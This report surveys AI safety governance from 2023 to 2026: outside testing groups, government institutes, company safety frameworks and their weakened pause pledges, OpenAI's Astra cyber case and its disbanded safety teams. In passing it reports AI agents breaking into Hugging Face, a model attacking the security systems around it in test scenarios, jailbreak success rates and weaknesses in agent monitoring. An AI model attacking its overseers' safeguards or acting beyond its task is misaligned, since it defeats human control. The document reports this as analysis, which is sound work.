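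Apollo Research's *About* page lists about 37 staff. Testing was once its first priority, but *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) puts research on how scheming arises ahead of evaluations, because testing today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

### The British and American institutes

Governments also built testing teams. The UK announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of the Bletchley summit. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". It tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, how well they act on their own, and how easily users can get around their safeguards. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, making it considerably larger than METR or Apollo.

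In the same month, the US set up its own AI Safety Institute within NIST, the standards agency. The Commerce Department wanted it to develop standards for the "safety, security, and testing of AI models". It began with much less money, as Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, and the two institutes jointly tested models from both companies later that year.

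Neither institute had the legal power to demand a model. But a government, unlike a non-profit, can offer developers classified knowledge about weapons and attackers. A biologist without a security clearance may not know which of a model's answers would help someone build a weapon.

Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February, and ministers announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June and was told to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks, and to assess foreign models. The change in Britain lends some support to the fear that severe risks would crowd out present harms. But ministers were responding to concerns about national security and economic growth, and there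 is little sign that the 2023 letters influenced them. Stanford HAI reports that other countries have set up similar bodies.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum is a non-profit whose members are AI developers, whereas the Partnership on AI had reserved half its board seats for non-profit organisations. The Forum aims to support safety research, agree on good practice and help its members share information about risks with each other and with governments.

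This is useful work that an outsider could not easily do. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards may well work against its rivals' models, and the company that discovers it may tell fellow members sooner than it would tell the public. But the Forum does not publish independent verdicts on its members' models. METR can publicly report a dangerous weakness it finds, within the limits of its agreements with the developer. The Forum has much less freedom to embarrass its members, because they help govern it.

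All three organisations have advised the US Congress, where this distinction is easy to miss. In June, the Forum's executive director testified to a House subcommittee about AI and cybersecurity (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The heads of METR and Apollo testified to the Senate about misbehaving AI agents in September. Legislators should ask the Forum what developers are willing to do, but they need the testers to find out whether the developers' models are safe.

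### Did AI advances cause these groups to form?

The dates suggest that they did, since most of the groups appeared within a year of ChatGPT.

| Advance | Group and date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large language models after GPT-3 (2020) | ARC Evals, 2022; METR from December 2023 | AI may change the world too quickly to "wait and see" |
| ChatGPT (November 2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023) | Apollo Research, May 2023 | Deception is a step towards many catastrophes |
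| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Developers should share safety research and good practice |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | UK AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | To "minimise surprise" from advances in AI |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | AI models need standards and tests |

METR fits this account least well, because ChatGPT cannot have prompted a project that was already under way. METR described 2023 as its first full year of operation, which means its work began in 2022, and it tested GPT-4 before the public had heard of the model. Its early homepage, from when it was called ARC Evals, mentioned ChatGPT only in a footnote about an anonymous user who had connected it to the internet and told it to destroy humanity.

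Apollo's case is less clear. It announced its founding 11 weeks after GPT-4 appeared, but the announcement mentions neither GPT-4 nor ChatGPT, and Apollo's researchers already had results from early experiments. Both groups were responding to overall AI progress, particularly where they expected it to lead, and seem to have been less influenced by any single product launch.

The outside testing groups also needed money and experienced people. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* records a start-up grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023, and the funder later added $2,178,700. Apollo had written that it would hire once it closed its funding gap, so philanthropy at least determined how quickly it grew. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped run Open Philanthropy, advised ARC Evals, and both Barnes and Christiano had learned about large models at OpenAI. Without donors and former laboratory staff, people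 might have responded to the same advances by writing more open letters and running fewer tests.

The money and the people also depended partly on AI progress, though. Donors gave more as the risks seemed nearer, and Christiano could not have learned to train large language models at OpenAI if nobody had been building them.

Advances in AI best explain the government institutes. Ministers could have read about the risks of AI for years, but they hired people to test language models only after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and then did so within months. The immediate cause was political attention, since the summit gave Britain a deadline and something to announce, but it is hard to see what would have drawn that attention in 2023 without the two products. Both the products and the politics probably led to the Forum, because its founders were about to face regulation and an industry body let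 them speak jointly.

### METR's access to OpenAI in late 2026

By 2026 the testers wanted access to more than finished models. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Apollo Research argued that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It proposed "embedded evaluators", outside testers with the same access as employees.

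METR has come closest to this at OpenAI. It investigated the July incident during a visit to OpenAI's premises that was planned for two days, and OpenAI invited METR's researchers back twice to examine more data. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses.

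OpenAI deserves some credit for giving access to people who were likely to find fault with it and for letting them publish, but it could have refused. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who examined the July incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They called for a federal body that could compel companies to provide documents and testimony after a serious incident and could bring in outside specialists such as METR.

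## From principles to capability thresholds, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 METR, then still called ARC Evals, proposed a way to make developers' promises about dangerous AI specific. A developer would state in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous for its existing precautions, and would promise to stop if a model gained them before better precautions were ready. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all adopted such policies, now known as safety frameworks. The frameworks led to real precautions, but developers have since weakened the promise to stop. Three US states have passed laws that require large developers to publish a framework, though the developers still decide most of what it contains.

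### METR's proposal

A responsible scaling policy moves a developer from "broad caution-oriented principles to specific commitments", according to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). "Scaling" here means making models more capable, whether through longer training or better tools. The policy works in five steps:

1. The developer names a capability that could contribute to a catastrophe.
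2. It tests its models for that capability, often enough to catch early signs.
3. It fixes a threshold, a test result that would show its current precautions are no longer enough.
4. It states which precautions a model beyond the threshold needs.
5. If a model crosses the threshold before those precautions are ready, the developer stops making more capable models until they are.

METR's main example was biological weapons. People with enough expertise could probably build them already, and a language model might supply that expertise to people who lack it. METR left the exact test to developers. For example, a developer could ask 40 biology graduates to write a laboratory protocol for growing a harmless virus that is as hard to handle as a dangerous one. Half would use the new model with its refusals switched off, and half would use only the internet. The developer would decide beforehand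 that the model has crossed the threshold if its users succeed at least twice as often as the internet users. If 4 of the 20 internet users and 11 of the 20 model users succeeded, the model would have crossed it.

METR thought such a model would need two precautions. Nobody, inside or outside the company, should be able to get its help with a biological weapon. The company should also be able to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, because a thief could remove the safeguards. If the developer can't prevent misuse, it must not let anyone use the model, including its own staff. If it can't prevent theft, it must protect the weights as well as it can and develop no further models with such abilities. If our developer has reliable safeguards but weak security, METR's example does not rule out selling the existing model, but the developer must improve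 its security before training another model with such abilities.

This rule specifies who must act, what they must do and when far more precisely than anything in the Asilomar principles. Its weakness is that the developer designs the test, chooses the pass mark and runs the experiment, even though a bad result delays its own product. METR therefore wanted outsiders to be able to criticise a developer's policy and verify that the developer was following it. It also warned against changing the policy in a "rushed or opaque way", but attached no penalty to a breach.

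METR hoped the idea would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, since development would halt only if tests found a danger. That requires accurate tests, and METR acknowledged that they might miss early signs of danger or constantly raise false alarms. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. In October 2023 it edited the proposal because readers feared that people would see it as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate global pause if countries could agree on one.

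### From one company's policy to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR described the idea in public. Anthropic credited the Alignment Research Center, METR's parent organisation at the time, with first suggesting the idea. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level had its own safeguards, which were stricter for more capable models. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, perhaps the most notable part was the commitment to pause if the company's ability to build stronger models outran its ability to make them safe.

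Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined because nobody knew what models at those levels would be like. It compared this approach to "building the airplane while flying it". It promised to write the measures for ASL-4 before any of its models reached ASL-3.

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step, so they may have underestimated the model. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, in a review it still publishes (Anthropic, 2026). It deserves credit for disclosing the lapses, but it also assessed their seriousness itself. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

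The policy's clearest success came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. To meet the standard, it had developed more accurate classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) cited these as evidence that the policy had made it build stronger safeguards. However, also in May 2025, the company amended the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. This amendment gives some support to the blogger thezvi's complaint in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that requirements changed "somewhat when inconvenient".

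OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework and a new team to run it. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises the framework as limiting the deployment or development of models according to their risk. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and called its thresholds "critical capability levels". Anthropic claims to have encouraged both frameworks. It has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI's documents partly support the claim. In footnotes to the second version of its framework, OpenAI acknowledged that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for which risks to track.

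In that second version, from April 2025, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and left it to its other policies. The newsletter Obsolete reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". It had dropped a promise to test versions of its models specially trained for risky subjects such as bioengineering. Adler was otherwise happy to see an update.

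At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This spread METR's idea to developers in Europe, Asia and the Middle East, but nobody was responsible for enforcing the commitments. In April 2025, according to Obsolete, Google had still not published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many considered the most capable model on the market. Fortune had reported that this broke Google's promises in Seoul and to the White House. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had also signed in Seoul. More than two years later, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Z.ai had no published framework and advised Mistral to publish a full one.

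### Thresholds, decisions and audits

Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and has revised it four times since, most recently in July. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons. OpenAI was still using its 2025 framework in September 2026. The table gives the thresholds in Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's framework, along with the main rules on decisions and audits.

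| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known biological or chemical weapons | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | The model gives "novices" with basic training meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 |
| Speeding up AI research | The model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one | "Critical" level: a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months, or the model is a superhuman research scientist |
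| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group of staff |
| Who oversees the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of its directors | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Who audits | Outside reviewers, in certain cases, and an annual outside check of procedures | Outside testers, if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and they are available |

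A model that tripled the pace of AI research would cross Anthropic's threshold, but it would reach OpenAI's Critical level only if OpenAI also considered it a superhuman researcher. OpenAI's lower level, "High", applies to a model that is as useful to each researcher as a capable mid-career engineer, and it requires better security but no halt.

Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave a lot to judgement, as Anthropic found when its models passed most of the quick biology tests. It could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. It applied the stricter safeguards despite the uncertainty. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want numerical thresholds, which would be easier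 to check, but a number would not have resolved the uncertainty about what the test results meant for the real world.

At both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the executives who decide whether a model is safe enough are also responsible for the company's revenue. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and the reviewers want that power removed. The reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release without the executives' agreement.

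Outside checks remain the least developed part of company safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a full external review only when one of its regular Risk Reports covers a model that crosses the AI research threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review, and it approves the choice of reviewers. The annual check covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right. In November 2026 OpenAI went further than its framework requires. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors of the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The reviewers recommended that Google DeepMind introduce an independent audit and that Meta set up a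 way of auditing its framework.

### How the promise to stop changed

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as the company's most significant update yet. The main change was to the pause commitment, its promise to stop training or releasing models under stated conditions.

| Version | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | To "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fall behind |
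| October 2024 | "Not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable |
| February 2026, if Anthropic is ahead | To delay as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| February 2026, if all close competitors can make a strong case that their models are safe | To delay until it matches them |

Anthropic now separates the precautions it will take regardless of what others do from a more ambitious list it recommends to the whole industry. It wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

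The new conditions don't cover a close race, the situation in which a pause matters most. Suppose Anthropic and two other developers are within two months of one another, and none can make a strong case that its next model is safe. Anthropic has no significant lead and its competitors lack strong safety measures, so neither condition applies. If the other two had adopted the same policy, none of the three would have to stop, even if each would gladly stop if the others did. OpenAI's Charter doesn't cover a close race either, because it deals with a careful rival that is ahead.

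Anthropic's reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went on without strong precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Total risk does depend on every developer, but the conclusion also depends on assuming that a pause by Anthropic would not persuade enough of its rivals to slow down. Anthropic had based its strategy on the opposite hope, that rivals would copy its precautions. Several did copy its framework, though adopting a document is much easier than pausing. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment before anything had tested it.

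A stronger argument in Anthropic's favour is that it might have been unable to keep the old promise without stopping indefinitely. It had envisaged securing future models against the most capable states. A report by the research organisation RAND describes that standard as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Dropping the promise openly was better than doing that. Still, METR had anticipated in 2023 that some capabilities might call for an indefinite pause, and it treated such a pause as something a policy could commit to.

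METR's proposal already let a developer keep going if it thought the risk from reckless rivals was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including lobbying hard for regulation. But the developer had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic kept some of this. If it relies heavily on comparisons with competitors to justify going ahead, the board and the Trust must approve, and it must report what it did to promote regulation. METR treated continuing as an exception that a developer had to declare, whereas version 3.0 requires Anthropic to stop only in the two cases in the table.

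OpenAI made its commitments conditional earlier, in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay "more protective than the other AI developer". That last condition demands little if the other developer has almost no safeguards, so the main limit is OpenAI's own estimate of the overall risk. The framework still requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of models at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

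In July 2026 the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. They thought this had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risks and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The texts of the Anthropic and OpenAI policies support the finding, though OpenAI's change was smaller. In their advice to each company, the reviewers asked Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not OpenAI or Meta, to reverse the change.

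One reviewer, Stuart Russell, told the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description is harsher than the policies themselves, since Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports why it believes the benefits justify the risks. But Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose "significant risks in absolute terms", which suggests that it would not always stop in that case.

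Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development in 2026, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the Institute, each wanted a pause to take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None of them defined what would start or end such a pause, or who would judge.

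### The Astra case

OpenAI's Astra model is the best test so far of whether a threshold changes what a developer does. The threshold was the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

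On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

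On 18 August, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Automated monitors now examined the models' activity and reasoning, and staff had to pause anything suspicious if they could not show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

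The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for both decisions. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a file. In tests designed to elicit attacks on the surrounding security systems instead of work on the assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of cases and Astra in none.

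Astra also refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would still have about a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model. Preventing misuse therefore depended heavily on the classifiers and account monitoring behind it. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and released Astra in September.

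The threshold led OpenAI to delay a valuable product, accept a large running cost and disclose a danger it could have kept quiet. But OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra, because training and tests that met the new requirements continued. This may have complied with the framework, which calls for a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI could say that it specified them on the day it announced the problem, though a reader of the framework might have expected a longer halt.

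OpenAI was also late in updating its framework. In 2025 it expected to do so before any model reached the Critical level, but in August 2026 it was still planning the revision. OpenAI therefore worked out the precautions while Astra was already in development. METR had wanted developers to identify the necessary precautions in advance rather than under commercial pressure.

The delay is also hard to attribute to the threshold alone. OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the July Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. It might have paused because of the break-in even without a framework. And OpenAI made the final judgement itself, 25 days after raising the alarm.

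On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause even when its policy did not require it. The announcement is evidence that a developer may stop without a binding commitment. But a pause in general release does not by itself prevent a company from training stronger models or using them internally, and the company can end a voluntary pause when it wants. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and proposes principles for legislation.

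### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report serious safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028.

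Anthropic counts these requirements as a success for its policy because it had hoped from the start that voluntary frameworks would inform laws. The laws supply some of what the frameworks lacked. A developer can no longer avoid criticism by publishing nothing, as several signatories of the Seoul commitments did. California also requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

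But the developer still chooses its thresholds and decides what happens when a model crosses them. Under the California law, a company could replace an unconditional promise to pause in its framework with a conditional one if it published the new text and its reasons within 30 days. A company can also leave its most ambitious promises out of the framework the law requires. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so breaking a promise in the policy would not necessarily break the law.

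The federal government can also use its power over exports to stop a release, whether or not the model has crossed a threshold in the developer's own framework. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department used this power to order the company to suspend it, citing national security. Developers still largely decide for themselves whether to stop training when a model reaches such a threshold.

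## OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

As long as developers decide for themselves when to stop, much depends on the employees who look for dangers and on whether anyone listens to them. OpenAI created four teams to do this work. It has disbanded three and denies a report that it disbanded the fourth, Preparedness, in July 2026.

| Team | Dates | Task | Leading figures | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
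| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Work out how to control AI much smarter than people | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | About 25 at the end |
| Preparedness | From October 2023; status disputed since July 2026 | Measure catastrophic risks from new models and guard against them | Aleksander Madry at first; Dylan Scandinaro from February 2026 | Unknown |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world are ready for AGI | Miles Brundage | Unknown |
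| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Promote OpenAI's mission | Joshua Achiam | Seven at the end |

### Superalignment's plan

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, less than four months after releasing GPT-4. Leike already led the company's alignment work, and Sutskever was its chief scientist and a co-founder. Most of the earlier alignment team moved to the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

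The two leaders gave their reasons in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT, works only as long as people can judge a model's answers. They expected people would be unable to reliably judge the answers of AI much smarter than themselves, and thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade. They gave themselves four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems. They would consider the problem solved only if their evidence convinced other machine learning and safety researchers.

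They did not plan to do most of the research themselves. They wanted to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, run it on a vast amount of computing power, and use it to align more capable systems. This involved three steps:

1. Train the automated researcher. Other AI systems would help people judge work that is too hard to judge unaided, and the team would study how a model trained on tasks people can check behaves on tasks they can't.
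2. Check the result with automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network.
3. Test the checks by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks catch them.

The third step matters because it tests whether the checks are reliable. If the team trains a model to slip subtle mistakes into safety research and the checks miss them, the team has no reason to trust the same checks when they find no fault with the real automated researcher.

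The plan is attractive because a company can buy computing power far faster than it can find alignment researchers, of whom there were only a few hundred in the world. But it seems circular, since the automated researcher must itself be aligned before anyone can rely on its work. Leike and Sutskever's answer was to aim for a system at about human level, which people still have some hope of supervising. This is reasonable if people can tell good alignment research from research that only looks good. They often can in programming, where they can run tests, but it is much less clear that they can judge an argument that some future system will be safe, which nobody can test in advance.

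### The promise of 20%

OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". "Compute" is computing power, mostly time on specialised chips. In a statement for the British AI summit that autumn, OpenAI said it meant the compute it had secured by June 2023.

That baseline makes the promise smaller than it sounds. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing work by June 2023, a fifth would be 20 units, or five a year when spread evenly over four years. If the company then bought more chips and used 200 units in 2024, those five units would be 2.5% of that year's total. This was still a large amount for a field that was used to very little, and Leike said at the time that 20% was "not a small amount".

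The wording also left open how OpenAI would count the compute. One person familiar with the team said that nobody ever settled how to calculate the 20% (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and nearly everything in the fourth. OpenAI had also promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", to which it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted compute used outside the Superalignment team. It was clear who had made the promise and roughly how much compute it covered, but there was no schedule, nobody to check, and no consequence if OpenAI fell short.

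### Can a weak model supervise a stronger one?

The team published its best-known experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in December 2023. People will one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are, but no such AI existed to study. The researchers therefore used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a strong model in place of the superintelligence.

The researchers first trained a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, on questions paired with correct answers. This model then answered new questions, many of them incorrectly. The researchers trained GPT-4 on these answers and compared it with a version trained on correct ones. If GPT-4 only imitated the small model's answers, it would do no better than the small model.

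To measure the result, the researchers asked how much of the gap between the two models the student had closed:

share of gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (best possible score − supervisor's score)

For example, suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right, GPT-4 trained on correct answers gets 80%, and GPT-4 trained on the small model's answers gets 70%. The last of these has then recovered half of the gap between the other two.

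GPT-4 consistently did better on language tasks than its supervisor, a smaller model. It had already learned most of what it needed in its original training, so the supervisor's answers mainly had to show it which task to perform. Encouraging GPT-4 to keep its own answer when it confidently disagreed with the supervisor improved the result. With this change, and a supervisor only at the level of GPT-2, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on those tasks. The results were much poorer when GPT-4 had to learn which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the task closest to how developers align their models.

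The experiment measured how well a cooperative model learns from a poor supervisor. GPT-4 was not trying to resist or deceive the smaller model, so Kahn overstated the result by describing it as successfully getting a weaker model to "control" a stronger one. The experiment also differs from human supervision of a superhuman model. A superhuman model that has read a great deal of human writing might predict people's mistakes very accurately and learn to repeat them because evaluators reward them. GPT-4 had no comparable familiarity with the small model's mistakes.

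Later theory suggests when the method should work. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the strong model's errors, which depend mainly on the weak model and the training objective. The weak model must perform well on new questions, and its confidence must match how often it is right. The strong model must not train for too long on the weak model's answers, or it starts to learn the weak model's mistakes. Under certain assumptions, when the output is a quantity, the strong model is guaranteed to outperform the weak one by at least the amount on which they disagree. These results are encouraging when the supervisor is slightly less capable than the model, but less so for people supervising a superintelligence, who may judge its work poorly and may not know how often they are wrong.

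### The end of Superalignment

The Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever left OpenAI in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. The company then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere.

Leike explained his departure in a series of posts. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, sometimes struggling to get the compute for its research.

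Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work supported the complaint about compute, telling Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20%. They said its allocation came from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and that the company's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between reviews. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. By then it had disbanded the team, which it had called its "chief basic research bet" on the problem. It could still have argued that it had not yet broken its promise, because most of the 20% was due in the fourth year, but outsiders cannot tell how much compute other teams later spent on the same problem.

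Kahn's sources disagreed about the cause. Five of them said the difficulties got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Sam Altman. Altman returned within days. Sutskever publicly regretted his part, lost his board seat and never came back to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. Both accounts may be correct, and in either case a project OpenAI had presented as critical to humanity's future depended on its leader's standing with the other executives.

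All these sources were anonymous, which would normally be a reason for caution, but they had good reason to withhold their names. OpenAI was requiring departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their equity if they criticised the company, so a former employee's silence was poor evidence of satisfaction. Altman said he had not known of the provision and was embarrassed by it, and OpenAI began to change its exit papers.

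Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by calling for "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. There is a serious case for this, because researchers learn quickly when they can try an idea on a real model. But Superalignment had been set up to work on a problem that did not appear in the models of 2024, and a team judged by the next release will tend to neglect such a problem.

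Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI that April, told Goldman for *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that some former Superalignment staff were still at the company, doing similar work in other teams. But by his count, about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. OpenAI said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and did not give its own count.

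### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when Miles Brundage, the team's senior advisor, resigned after six years at the company. Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives and board, defined readiness as the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. In his farewell essay, he concluded that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, and neither was the rest of the world. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this, and he distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time.

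Brundage was much less critical than Leike. He wanted to work on policy in the non-profit sector, where he could publish more freely, and OpenAI had offered to support that work. He accepted that a company may restrict what its researchers publish, but he felt the restrictions had "become too much". He had also told the executives and the board much of what he thought they needed to do. The newsletter suggests that he left because they weren't listening, but he did not say so, and he may have left because he had finished giving his advice.

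OpenAI distributed the team's work. A group studying AI's economic effects went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and Brundage helped transfer some other projects to Mission Alignment, a team that Joshua Achiam was building.

Altman had announced Mission Alignment on 25 September 2024, the day OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said she was leaving. The team was meant to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, so it was only partly a safety team. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams in early 2026 and made Achiam its "chief futurist". He had also left by August.

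Projects that moved from AGI Readiness to Mission Alignment therefore had to change teams twice in about 18 months. OpenAI usually points out that a disbanded team's work can continue elsewhere, but each move gives the new manager a chance to drop the work without announcing it.

### Preparedness before the dispute

The Preparedness team had a more immediate task than Superalignment. OpenAI announced the team in October 2023, shortly before the British summit, because it expected new models to bring "increasingly severe risks". According to OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, the team would track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks in four areas: persuasion tailored to individuals, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models that copy themselves and adapt. It would also write the policy that became the Preparedness Framework.

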